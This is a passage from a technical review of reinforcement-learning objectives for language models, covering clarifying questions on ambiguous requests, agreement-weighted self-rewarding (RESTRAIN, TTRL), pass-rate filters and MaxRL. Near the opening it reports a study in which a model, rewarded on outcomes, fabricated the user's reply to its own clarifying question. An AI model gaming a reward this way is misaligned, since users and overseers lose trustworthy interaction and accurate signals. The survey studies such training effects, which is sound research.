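The most fragile assumption is that the grader credits asking, since a grader that accepts only a query makes a = 0. Crediting the final outcome may not be enough either. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) removed an explicit bonus for deciding to ask but still rewarded the outcome and the information gained. The model then asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests, and the questions it did ask failed about twice as often, in many cases because the model wrote the user's answer itself.

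The value of a also depends on the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, and the assistant doesn't know the limit. With such users, a would vary from one conversation to the next and could differ between people who want A and people who want B.

Real training sets are also unlikely to repeat the same request many times with different stored answers. If the film request appears once, with reading B stored, the model can reach p = 1 by memorising that query, and log-success will push it there especially hard. The 70/30 result applies only to groups of requests that the model cannot tell apart, such as many differently worded requests in which a budget might cover one genre or two.

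The calculation also assumes exact gradients. With groups of 8 rollouts, GRPO's weights at very high and very low p are finite, its threshold for asking drops from 0.79 to about 0.72, and the trap at a = 0.8 disappears. For log-success, small groups mainly add noise. Zheng shows that when one rollout in eight succeeds, ordinary reward training without a baseline multiplies that rollout's gradient by 1/8, while the finite-group version of log-success uses it at full strength, so a single lucky rollout can change the model a lot. Zheng concludes that the best weighting depends on this noise and on how one measures success, though the analysis treats prompts as if they shared no parameters.

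Fan simulated training with shared parameters, using 20 classes of problems with five possible answers each. Where nothing distinguished the problems within a class, GRPO pushed p below 0.01 on every problem whose correct answer had started out in the minority. The truncated log-success method with 8 rollouts did so on 59% of them. This agrees with the film calculation, but the simulated model is very simple. Fan also trained a real 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO for 150 steps. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct stayed at 83.6% on one benchmark and fell from 56.7% to 53.7% on a harder one. Rare correct answers may still disappear in practice, but they didn't do so quickly in this run.

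Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Under expected reward with a penalty of strength 0.1, a model that starts at q = 0.5 would end at about 0.98, and one that starts at 0.1 would end at about 0.86, so neither keeps B at 30%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that such a penalty makes the trained model inherit the starting model's bias instead of matching people's preferences.

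### Whether users want the readings in proportion

If someone makes the film request once and can't answer a clarifying question, a model that always answers A gives the intended answer 70% of the time. A model that matches the frequencies does so only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because it often answers B to people who want A. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) argues that the goal of a question-answering system is often to maximise reward, not to match a distribution of answers. That seems right for a single attempt at this request.

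It's less clear which model is better when people can try again. With two independent attempts, the matching model produces the intended answer at least once for 79% of requests, compared with 70% for the model that always answers A. It also gives people who want B some chance of getting it, which the other model never does. Sometimes users need to know the proportions themselves. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80.

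Keeping a rare reading in use can also help the model learn to recognise it later. In another of Fan's simulations, the problems contained clues to the right answer, but the model learned to use them ten times more slowly than it learned which answers were common. After training, the model's most likely answer was correct on 78.7% of test problems under GRPO and 81.6% under truncated log-success. When the model learned both at the same speed, the figures were 82.2% and 82.3%. Fan leaves open which case is closer to real language models.

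Even where both readings matter, a user may not want the model to pick one at random. A response that sets out both, as in Saparina and Lapata's work, lets the user choose. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient in one response. The lists contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for three separate answers sampled from a model trained to give one. But the list was worse for someone who will act on only one answer, because its first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, while a single answer from the other model was correct 50% of the time.

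## Smaller updates where the model disagrees with itself

The objectives so far need a grader with a reference answer. Developers often have prompts without reference answers, so some methods train on the model's own consensus. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the training code samples a group of rollouts, takes the most common final answer as the reference, and runs GRPO against it. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) modifies this method so that prompts on which the model disagrees with itself produce smaller updates. Its weights depend on how often the rollouts agree, which can differ greatly from how often they succeed when a request has two readings.

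### How RESTRAIN sets its weights

The first step happens once, before training, and the others happen each time a prompt comes up:

1. Sample n rollouts from the frozen base model and find the share s of the most common answer. The prompt weight is u = g(s).
2. Sample n new rollouts from the current model (16 in the experiments) and count each distinct answer.
3. If no answer occurs at least κ times, set all rewards to zero and give every rollout an advantage of −δ.
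4. Otherwise, treat each distinct answer in turn as the reference (a "pseudo-label"), compute a GRPO update for each, and average the updates with weights proportional to g(share of that answer).
5. Multiply the result by u.

The function g is a Gaussian curve, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, write out as

g(s) = exp( −(s − k)² / (2σ²) ).

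Yu and colleagues want g to rise with agreement over the whole range from 0 to 1, which requires k = 1. The examples here also use σ = 0.5, the best value in their tests of step 4. A prompt's weight is then 1 if its rollouts are unanimous, 0.61 if the top share is half, and 0.17 if all 16 rollouts differ, so the weight can shrink an update but never removes it.

Step 4 exists because the right answer is often in the minority. Yu and colleagues found that, on their mathematics prompts, at least one of 64 rollouts was correct much more often than the majority answer was. Step 3 covers prompts with so little agreement that probably no rollout is correct.

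With one update per batch, the average gradient of the penalty in step 3 is −δ/n times the gradient of the probability that no answer reaches κ votes. The penalty therefore trains the model to repeat some answer at least κ times, whether or not that answer is right. The paper describes the penalty as encouraging the model to explore other lines of reasoning, but the algebra suggests otherwise.

### Agreement and success probability

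If a prompt is graded against a single reference answer, its success probability p cannot exceed the true share of the model's most common answer, because the reference is at best that answer. Low agreement therefore implies a low p, but p can also be low when agreement is high, because the most common answer may be wrong.

Suppose a request has two readings, and the model adopts each half the time and then answers correctly 90% of the time. Each reading's correct answer appears in 45% of the rollouts, and the other 10% are scattered errors. The prompt's weight drops to 0.55, while a clear question that the model also answers correctly 90% of the time would keep a weight of 0.98. A prompt for which 95% of rollouts give the same wrong answer would keep a weight of 0.995.

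| Prompt | Top share | Prompt weight | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings, each answered correctly 90% of the time | 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 with one stored answer, 0.90 if either counts |
| Clear question, 90% correct | 90% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Clear question, 95% share one wrong answer | 95% | 0.995 | at most 0.05 |
| Film request, 95% limit the budget for both genres | 95% | 0.995 | 0.95 or at most 0.05, depending on the stored query |

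The prompt weight multiplies an update that the pseudo-labels have already shaped. If 20 rollouts on the two-reading request include nine for each correct answer and two with different stray answers, the updates for the two readings nearly cancel. Before the prompt weight is applied, each correct rollout gets a combined advantage of only +0.02, while each stray gets −0.22. TTRL would use only one reading as its pseudo-label, giving that reading's rollouts +1.11 and all the others −0.90. On an evenly split request, RESTRAIN therefore mostly trains against the stray answers and barely reinforces either reading.

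This balance is fragile. If the split is ten to eight instead, the leading reading gets +0.09 and the other −0.06, so the lead tends to grow. If one of the remaining responses is a clarifying question and the training code counts it as an answer, it gets the same −0.22 as an error. The reward then discourages asking, so for a model that seldom asks, the reduced prompt weight would slow the loss of that habit.

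On the clear question with the shared error, the 19 wrong rollouts out of 20 each get an advantage of +0.16, and the one dissenting rollout gets −3.12, even if it is correct. TTRL would penalize it more, at −4.36. If all 20 agree, every advantage is zero and the error remains.

### Why the weights stay fixed

A wrong answer that leads the vote earns reward, becomes more common, and leads the next vote by more. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Prompt weights based on the current model would strengthen the loop. As an answer's share grew from 45% to 95%, the prompt's weight would grow from 0.55 to 0.995, so the prompt would count for more in training because earlier training had made the model more confident.

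Yu and colleagues call this a spurious feedback loop and avoid it by computing the prompt weights once, from the frozen base model. When they recomputed the weights during training, accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps, while the run with fixed weights kept improving. A run that gave every prompt a weight of 1 learned slightly faster at first, but fell behind and dropped sharply after 1,500 steps.

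Fixed weights break only part of the loop, because steps 3 and 4 still count the current model's votes. Also, if the base model splits its votes on a prompt, that prompt keeps its low weight for the whole run, even after the model has learned to handle it.

### What the prompt weights contributed

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k-MATH, a set of 14,000 English mathematics problems, without using the reference answers. They then averaged accuracy over four mathematics and two science benchmarks. The untrained model scored 38.0%, TTRL 42.2%, RESTRAIN 51.0%, and GRPO with the reference answers 51.4%. RESTRAIN nearly matched GRPO because of the science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and GRPO 49.0%.

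A second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, reached 35.8% with RESTRAIN, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for GRPO with references. On 5,000 synthetic reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 49.5% with RESTRAIN and 41.8% with TTRL. Yu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the questions from three mathematics benchmarks, without the answers, and it averaged 41.4% with RESTRAIN and 35.3% with TTRL.

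They then removed one component at a time from the main run:

| Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k-MATH | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 51.0% |
| Without prompt weights | 47.7% |
| Without the penalty | 42.1% |
| Without weighted pseudo-labels (majority answer only) | 37.5% |

The prompt weights matter least of the three, and they mainly help on science questions even though they are applied to mathematics prompts. Removing them barely changes the average on the mathematics benchmarks, from 46.1% to 46.3%, but lowers the score on one science benchmark, MMLU-STEM, from 80.9% to 63.8%. The score on the other, GPQA-Diamond, falls from 40.2% to 37.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest that training without reference answers reduces overfitting to mathematics, but that doesn't explain why the prompt weights in particular should help.

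The result is also fairly sensitive to its settings. The penalty threshold κ works best at 3 votes out of 16, and a threshold of 2 or 5 lowers the average to about 43%. Changing σ in the pseudo-label weights from 0.5 to 0.25 or 1 lowers it to 42.2% or 37.0%, respectively. These comparisons use the same six benchmarks as the main result, so some of the advantage may come from tuning the settings to those benchmarks.

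In an independent comparison, Wang, Liu and colleagues re-ran RESTRAIN on four models and got less favourable results. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it beat TTRL only on Qwen3-8B-Base, by 34.8% to 34.5%, and trailed by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the other three. They trained for one pass through the data instead of 20 and kept each method's best checkpoint on a validation set. Both choices reduce the benefit of a method that mainly prevents collapse late in training, so the two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other.

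Neither group measured any effect on ambiguous prompts. Yu and colleagues trained on problems with definite answers and tested on mathematics and science questions. They did not record whether the model asked for clarification, listed possible interpretations or abstained. They justify the weights by observing that smaller majorities were less often correct on clear problems. When a request has two good answers, a majority can also be small because the votes split between them.

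### Whether ambiguous requests split the votes

The 45% example assumes that the model adopts both readings equally often. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how often models do something similar, using 539 factual questions in three versions. The first version has one answer, the second accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks the context needed to choose a reading. On the third version, five language models almost never asked for clarification. They usually committed to one reading, and their sampled answers agreed with each other. Scores based on agreement therefore showed less uncertainty on these questions than on clear questions that the models got wrong.

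Under a rule like RESTRAIN's, such questions would keep most of their weight, as the film request does in the table. Prompts in the second version could lose weight because the models spread their answers over several valid ones. For example, "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is clear, but if a model names a camel, a scorpion and a lizard in different attempts, its answers would look like uncertainty.

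*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) argues instead that disagreement within one model reveals ambiguity in the data, while disagreement between models reveals gaps in their knowledge. Both findings can hold, because a model's votes reveal an ambiguity only if the model switches readings between rollouts. *Why Don't You Know?* used short factual questions and mostly tested models that answer without long reasoning. A model that reasons at length might switch more often, or might detect the ambiguity and still settle on one reading.

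The shared wrong answer in the other example is easier to find in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured how much five sampled answers varied in meaning on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wrong answers varied only slightly more than right ones. The measure scored 0.58 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

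### Later methods that weight by agreement

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that plain GRPO with majority voting reinforces weak majorities especially strongly. If a fraction f of the rollouts give the majority answer, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of √((1−f)/f), which is 2 when f is 20% and 0.5 when f is 80%. The paper proposes rewarding the majority answer only when its share is large and well ahead of its rivals. If the answers to a request were evenly split, none would then be rewarded.

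Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a majority can be wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a less likely answer. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of the second error is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where m is the number of rollouts and ρ is the probability of the correct answer. More rollouts reduce this error, but when the most likely answer is wrong, they only make it look more certain. When two readings are equally likely, ρ is ½ and the bound doesn't shrink with more rollouts, so chance decides which reading gets the majority.

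Their method trains on pairs of majority and minority responses, and limits the update more tightly when the majority is small. Replacing this rule with a constant setting lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on one mathematics benchmark and from 73.3% to 72.3% on another. The method sets the limit from the current model's votes, whereas RESTRAIN fixes its prompt weights before training. It also stores earlier unanimous answers and trains on them again if the majority later changes. Its success suggests that the collapse Yu and colleagues saw isn't inevitable when the weights are updated during training, although two of the 30 runs also collapsed.

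Wang, Liu and colleagues get a similar weighting by averaging each rollout's advantage over many groups it could have belonged to. A rollout that is in the majority in some groups and the minority in others gets advantages that partly cancel, so uncertain prompts produce smaller updates. Rescaling every prompt to undo this shrinkage gave Qwen3-8B-Base an average score of 35.3%, compared with 37.1% for rescaling the whole batch, which kept the differences between prompts. This is perhaps the cleanest evidence that smaller updates on uncertain prompts help, but it again comes from mathematics training and benchmarks with definite answers.

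These methods all inherit the model's confident errors. *PaceReasoner* (2026), which also weights rewards by the strength of the consensus, says this strength is "not a calibrated correctness probability". *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* proposes estimating rewards with several models instead of one. That can expose an error that only one model makes, but models with similar training data may share a misconception or prefer the same reading of a request.

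The same kind of weighting appears in training on human preferences. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to examples on which annotators agree, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer. If annotators disagree because they read a request differently, this weighting would reduce the influence of the examples that show the request is ambiguous.

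Neither Wang, Wang and colleagues nor Wang, Liu and colleagues tested ambiguous prompts. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) does train on requests with missing, ambiguous or contradictory premises, but it changes what the grader rewards instead of weighting prompts by agreement.

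## Leaving out prompts with very low pass rates

RESTRAIN shrinks the update from a doubtful prompt, but never to zero. Many training pipelines leave out prompts that the model rarely or never solves, which gives them a weight of zero. Skipping a group of rollouts that all fail loses nothing, because the group has no gradient under GRPO. But a group with one success in sixteen does have a gradient, so a filter that skips it discards something the model could have learned from.

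### Skipping groups that all succeed or all fail

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, part of an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University called *DAPO* (2025). Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each.
2. Drop every prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.
3. If fewer than 512 prompts remain, draw more and repeat.
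4. Update the model on the full batch.

The argument for this rule is that updates become noisier as the model improves, because it solves more prompts on every attempt and fewer groups contribute to each update. If 40% of groups are uniform, a batch of 512 has only about 307 useful ones. Dynamic sampling would draw about 853 groups to get 512 useful ones.

This filter doesn't change how much prompts count relative to one another. On average, the update points in the same direction as GRPO's with the same group size, but it is larger because groups that contribute no gradient are no longer included in the average. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO biases training toward medium difficulty, since a fixed group size leaves many hard prompts without any successes. That is true, but plain GRPO has the same bias. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling and counters the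 bias by giving more weight to correct answers on hard prompts.

One small exception is that DAPO's reward includes a penalty for overlong answers, which can differ between rollouts that are all wrong. The filter depends only on correctness, so it discards that signal about length.

*DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems. Adding dynamic sampling to the recipe's other changes raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, from 42% to 50%. Total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps.

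Dynamic sampling can slow each step substantially, though. In a five-step measurement for *MiMo* (2025), a report on an open-weight 7-billion-parameter model, training ran 2.45 times as fast without dynamic sampling as with a simple version of it. Better scheduling recovered most of the lost speed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation and did not improve accuracy with groups of 8. It suggests that the filter may remove a prompt's correct responses and leave the worse ones, but this doesn't match DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups.

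### Screening with a few rollouts

Dynamic sampling still generates 16 rollouts for every prompt it drops. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses less compute on these prompts by generating 4 to 8 rollouts first. If those rollouts all succeed or all fail, it drops the prompt. Otherwise it generates the rest, up to 24 in total, and trains on all of them.

Their justification uses the signal-to-noise ratio of a prompt's estimated gradient, which is the squared length of its average divided by its variance. For N rollouts, and for p below 1/4 or above 3/4, they prove that

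signal-to-noise ratio < 4N × p(1−p).

With 24 rollouts and p = 0.01, the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 0.95, so the noise outweighs the signal. Zhang and colleagues add in a web summary of the work that inference compute grows with N, so the learning signal from a very hard prompt per unit of compute is at most about its pass rate.

A larger objective weight cannot fix a prompt's poor signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies signal and noise equally. But the bound applies to each prompt separately. If a thousand prompts all push the model toward the same habit, such as asking about an unclear budget, their signals add up while much of their noise cancels, so together they can teach the habit even if each has a poor ratio.

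Unlike dynamic sampling, screening loses usable signal. When a group of 24 rollouts has a single success, that success is among the first 4 only one time in six. Otherwise, SPEED-RL stops before finding it. Averaged over all possible groups, with RLOO and 4 screening rollouts, a prompt with p = 0.01 keeps 20% of its usual weight and a prompt with p = 0.5 keeps 88%. The harder prompt's weight therefore falls from 4% of the easier one's to 0.9%.

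Zhang and colleagues prove that SPEED-RL with RLOO still maximises an increasing function of p, so a model that solves every prompt remains optimal. That conclusion doesn't apply to the film request with two stored answers, because no model can always get it right. SPEED-RL treats success and failure symmetrically, so a model that cannot ask for clarification would still end up always choosing the more common reading.

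Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and measured how long they took to reach set accuracies on mathematics tests. SPEED-RL was 3.3 times as fast on average, with a range of 1.1 to 6.1. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DAPO's problems with RLOO, reached 45% on held-out problems in 3.6 hours instead of 13.5. According to a note dated September 5, 2025 at the start of the preprint, it contains an issue under investigation and the results may change.

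Screening can save this much because so many prompts yield no correct answers. In a sample of 1,000 DAPO problems, the smaller model failed all 50 attempts on about 34%, and the larger one on 25.8%.

### Keeping a middle band

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, generate all 16 rollouts for a prompt, then keep the prompt only if its pass rate falls within a band, for example from 20% to 80%. They draw more prompts until the batch is full. This band excludes groups with one, two or three successes, even though these groups have sizeable gradients. Under GRPO, the factor that scales the update is still 78% as large for a group with three successes as for a group with eight.

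Their theoretical argument measures how far the ideal model, under a KL penalty of strength β, lies from the starting model. They derive a lower bound on that distance,

p(1−p) / (2β²),

which is largest at p = 0.5. But the derivation relies on a second-order approximation that works only when β is large compared with the reward. The exact distance is

log(1 − p + p × e^(1/β)) − p/β.

The exact distance peaks at p = 0.42 for β = 1 and at p = 0.10 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the bound also fails in the middle of the range. At p = 0.5 it equals 12.5, while the exact distance is only about 4.3. With a weak penalty, this is therefore an argument for hard prompts, and support for a middle band has to come from noise and experiments.

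The experiments support this. Bae and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems, after a short supervised phase. The average score on five benchmarks was 26.3% without a filter, 27.3% when they dropped only uniform groups, and just over 30% when they kept only prompts with pass rates from 30% to 70%. Filtered runs could exceed plain GRPO's best validation reward in 60% of its training time. A range of 40% to 60% was too narrow to be efficient, because filling each batch took so many rollouts.

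Filters that cut only one end of the pass-rate range did worse than no filter. This was true even of a filter that dropped only groups without a correct answer. Those groups have no accuracy signal, so losing it can't explain the worse result. The cause may be random variation between runs, or the extra rewards for format and language, which can differ among wrong answers.

The table shows how likely each filter is to train on a prompt when it draws it.

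| Filter | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling, 16 rollouts | 15% | 56% | 81% | about 100% |
| SPEED-RL, 4 screening rollouts | 4% | 19% | 34% | 88% |
| 20–80% band, 16 rollouts | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 7% | 98% |

### Predicting the pass rate

All three filters spend rollouts on prompts that they then drop. MoPPS, the method of Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, avoids this by predicting each prompt's success probability from its past results:

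1. Give every prompt a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats all values of p as equally likely.
2. Draw a random set of candidate prompts, and for each one draw a value of p from its distribution.
3. Train on the prompts whose drawn values are closest to 0.5.
4. Add each trained prompt's successes to the first number of its distribution and its failures to the second, after shrinking older results toward the starting values.

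The random draw in step 2 gives uncertain prompts a chance of selection. If a new prompt's first eight attempts all fail, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1 and about a 1% chance of producing a draw above 0.4. The published algorithm updates estimates only for the prompts it trains on, so this estimate stays the same even if the model has since learned to solve the prompt. MoPPS removes prompts less strictly than a band does, but an unlucky first group can keep a prompt out of training for a long time.

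Qu and colleagues adopt the argument that prompts with pass rates near 0.5 have the most informative gradients. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH. The average score on five benchmarks was 51.8% with their method, MoPPS, 52.0% with dynamic sampling and 48.6% with random selection. MoPPS and random selection each used 737,000 rollouts, about a quarter of the 2.9 million used by dynamic sampling. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles like the one about 952, MoPPS matched dynamic sampling with 21% of the rollouts. Performance in the random-selection run on MATH collapsed during training, so much of MoPPS's gain over random selection there may come from avoiding that collapse.

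### A band applied to a mixed training set

How much a band reduces the influence of ambiguous prompts depends on their pass rates. Suppose a training set has 800 clear prompts and 200 ambiguous ones, and that the model usually follows a different reading from the stored one:

| Number of prompts | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 160 | 480 | 160 |
| Ambiguous | 140 | 50 | 10 |

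With 16 rollouts, a 20–80% band keeps about 472 clear prompts and 50 ambiguous ones in each pass through the data, so the ambiguous share falls from 20% to 9.6%. Plain GRPO already reduces the ambiguous prompts' share of the total effective weight to about 14.4%, and dynamic sampling does not change that. The band reduces the share by another third. On almost all the ambiguous prompts that remain, the model already picks the stored reading about half the time.

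Losing the other 150 may do no harm. If the grader accepts only the stored query, the 140 hard ones would mostly have trained the model to guess an unusual reading. But if the grader also rewards a clarifying question, the model could learn to ask from these prompts. If it succeeds on them only when it asks, in one rollout out of twenty, dynamic sampling would reinforce the question in 56% of their groups, and the band in only 0.7%.

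The band can also keep the model from abandoning a rarer reading. In the film example, where the stored query follows reading A in 70% of cases, GRPO pushes the model toward always answering A. Once the model answers A more than 80% of the time, its pass rate is usually above the band on A instances and below it on B instances, so the filter drops most of both. When the model answers A 90% of the time, the push toward A is about 12% as strong as it would be without the filter. Training on this task therefore nearly stops while the model still gives reading B in a tenth of its answers, although updates from other prompts could change that.

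### Why developers remove unsolved problems

Reports on open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 often describe removing problems that a model never solves, but for different reasons. *Magistral* looks for problems "neither too easy nor too hard". Mistral sampled 16 solutions for each problem and removed any problem that the model never solved or solved too often. This filter and a check for wrong reference answers cut 501,000 mathematics problems to 38,000. *Ring-lite* (2025) discards problems that neither its own distilled model nor DeepSeek-R1 could solve, with the stated aim of getting useful gradients. It checks answers in a separate step with language models and human experts.

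*MiMo* is more explicit about faulty data. Its developers removed problems that advanced reasoning models could not solve, on the grounds that such problems are "either too difficult or contain incorrect answers". *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) mentions an accuracy-based filter against "trivial or degenerate problems", which could cover both overly difficult problems and those with incorrect answers.

Developers who object to badly worded prompts tend to look for them directly. *SRPO* (2025) removes ambiguous questions and those with wrong solutions during a verification stage. In *Act Wisely* (2026), which covers models that use tools and images, an AI judge excludes severely ambiguous prompts so that the model does not fit noise. A second filter then drops prompts that the model solves in none or all of 8 attempts. *TACO* (2026) uses a similar judge but then removes only prompts that the model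 always solves. *Sage-Med* (2026), which covers medical models, removes incomplete tasks and validates reference answers before estimating difficulty.

For ambiguous prompts, such a judge matters more than any pass-rate filter. In the mixed set above, a judge that caught every ambiguous prompt would remove them all, including those the model solves half the time.

*Magistral*, *MiMo* and *Ring-lite* do not count how many of the unsolved problems they removed were faulty. Related results suggest that a weak model's failure to solve a problem is little evidence that the problem is faulty. Chakma and colleagues found that further sampling solved more than half of one set of discarded prompts. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, selected 47,844 mathematics problems that the larger model Qwen3-30B solves more than half the time. Over 60% of these were problems that the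 smaller Qwen2.5-7B rarely or never solved. Most of the selected problems probably have correct reference answers, since the larger model reaches those answers so often, yet a filter based on the smaller model would discard most of them.

Mistral's developers had the same concern. They used a first round of filtered data to train a stronger model, then graded the whole original set again with it. They write that a single pass with the weaker model would probably have discarded many difficult but valid problems. When no solution to a programming problem passed a test but the solutions largely agreed on its output, they corrected the test by replacing its expected output with the most common one.

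### Measuring again

A filter that runs once before training removes a prompt for good, whereas one that measures pass rates during training removes it only until the next time it comes up. With 8 rollouts per prompt, a one-time filter that drops unsolved prompts would discard 66% of prompts with success probability p = 0.05.

Measuring pass rates repeatedly seems to work better in practice than measuring them once. In tests by Bae and colleagues, the best variant that filtered prompts once before training beat plain GRPO by 2.1 points, while the best band applied during training beat it by nearly 4. Qu and colleagues tested a version of MoPPS that never updated its initial estimates. It did well early on, but its accuracy declined later as the estimates went out of date. Fixed weights worked better in RESTRAIN, but those came from the model's own votes, whereas MoPPS measures success against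 reference answers.

Developers can also bring removed prompts back deliberately. As Magistral Medium improved, Mistral added harder problems that earlier filtering had removed. MiMo's developers found that removing easy, already solved problems entirely made training unstable, so they kept these problems in a pool and drew from it 10% of the time.

Fatemi's method also keeps a pool of unsolved problems. It gives each problem a priority of p(1−p), moves problems with no successes to the pool, and retests three of them every 10 steps. If the model sometimes solves a retested problem, that problem returns to normal training. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 problems, the method did better than random selection for most of 250 steps, but longer runs levelled off.

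The unsolved pool kept growing throughout the trial. Three retests every 10 steps allowed only about 75 retests in the whole run, and a problem with p = 0.05 has a 34% chance of at least one success in 8 new rollouts. More frequent retests would bring back more of these problems, but would also use more rollouts on problems the model still cannot solve.

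## Giving hard prompts more weight

Filters drop unsolved prompts on the assumption that most of them are faulty or too hard to be useful. Several methods published in 2026 instead give rare successes more weight than common ones, on the assumption that they are more useful for training. These methods can teach a model to solve problems that remain unsolved under GRPO. They also magnify the grader's mistakes, because on a prompt that the model almost never solves, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only "success" in the group.

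### Dividing by the number of successes

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, called MaxRL, approximates log-success training. Its derivation uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1−p)^(k−1) × ∇p. Dividing by k and summing over all k gives

∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + … = [1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + …] × ∇p = ∇p / p,

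which is the gradient of log p. Log-success training therefore improves the chance of success for every number of attempts, while ordinary reward training improves only pass@1. On a prompt with p = 0.01, the pass@1 term supplies just 1 of the total weight of 100.

The code change is small. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful rollouts and divides by the number of rollouts. MaxRL divides by the number of successes instead, then subtracts the average gradient of all rollouts to reduce noise. Each rollout's advantage becomes its reward minus the pass rate, divided by the pass rate. If no rollout succeeds, MaxRL skips the prompt.

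When 8 of 16 rollouts succeed, MaxRL and GRPO both assign +1 to each success and −1 to each failure. When only one succeeds, MaxRL assigns +15 to the success and −1 to each failure, while GRPO assigns +3.87 and −0.26.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* first tested MaxRL on small problems. In one, a 3-million-parameter model learned to find paths through text mazes, training on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and with 16 rollouts it did better than GRPO with 128. In another, a 360-million-parameter language model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower at first, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and kept improving.

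The main result comes from Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem. On four benchmarks, the MaxRL models matched or beat the GRPO models on a single attempt. They needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to reach the same pass@k as a GRPO model, hence the claim of "up to 20×" better test-time efficiency. This gain requires a perfect verifier to pick out the correct attempt. Programming tests or a proof checker can come close, but only the user knows which reading of the film request is right, so the user would have to look at several queries to benefit.

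MaxRL also kept pass rates on individual prompts spread out, while GRPO and RLOO drove them toward 0 and 1. This is consistent with MaxRL preserving less common ways of answering, though the experiments used problems with definite answers.

Giving hard prompts more weight can greatly increase the influence of ambiguous ones. In the mixed training set from the previous section, 20% of the prompts were ambiguous, and most of those had a p of 0.05. Under idealised GRPO they received 14.4% of the total effective weight. Exact log-success training would give them 28%, and MaxRL with 16 rollouts would give them about 23%. As with filtering, whether the extra weight helps depends on whether the grader also rewards a clarifying question.

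Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CurveRL*, reject the idea that maximum likelihood is the natural standard here. They argue that it is optimal in classical statistics on the assumption that a fixed population generates the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data and changes as it trains. Their method weights each prompt by how its pass rate ranks among those of the other prompts and by how many prompts have similar pass rates. They report better results than GRPO on several reasoning benchmarks. So a method can work well by favouring some prompts over others without using log p as its objective.

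### Rare high scores

Tail-likelihood training (Ramasubramanian et al.) extends MaxRL to graded rewards. For every threshold between 0 and 1, it divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts whose reward exceeds it. A rollout's weight is its total credit over all thresholds, and its advantage is that weight minus the group's average weight.

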